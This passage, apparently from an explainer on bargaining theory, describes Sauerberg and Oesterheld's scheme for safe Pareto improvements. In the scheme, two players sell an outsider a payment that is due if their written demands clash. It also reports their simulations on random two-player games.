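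Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found another way to preserve the fear of conflict. The players bargain by writing on slips of paper. Beforehand, they agree on what each pair of slips will mean and sell an outsider the right to a payment if they clash. Suppose Claudia and Laura each write either "everything" or "I don't insist". If both write "everything", they split the wine, which is worth ½ to each, and each pays the outsider 1.5. Each ends up with −1, the same as if they had fought, so they have no reason to bargain more boldly. If each writes "everything" a third of the time, the outsider can expect to receive 3 in one meeting out of nine. If he pays the full expected value of ⅓ for this right, Claudia and Laura get ⅙ each in advance. Their average payoff rises from ⅓ to ½ each, which is what they would get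 if neither could commit.

This scheme assumes that the players can pay each other and the outsider in something as valuable as wine, and have enough of it to pay what they owe. The outsider must not influence how they play, and they must not commit to a strategy before he buys, or they could raise the price by promising to clash. They must also learn nothing about each other's intentions from what he pays.

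Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe improvement on two-player games with random payoffs, using 50,000 games of each size. Improvements were available much more often when the players could pay each other, but payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because every payment that helps one player comes from the other.
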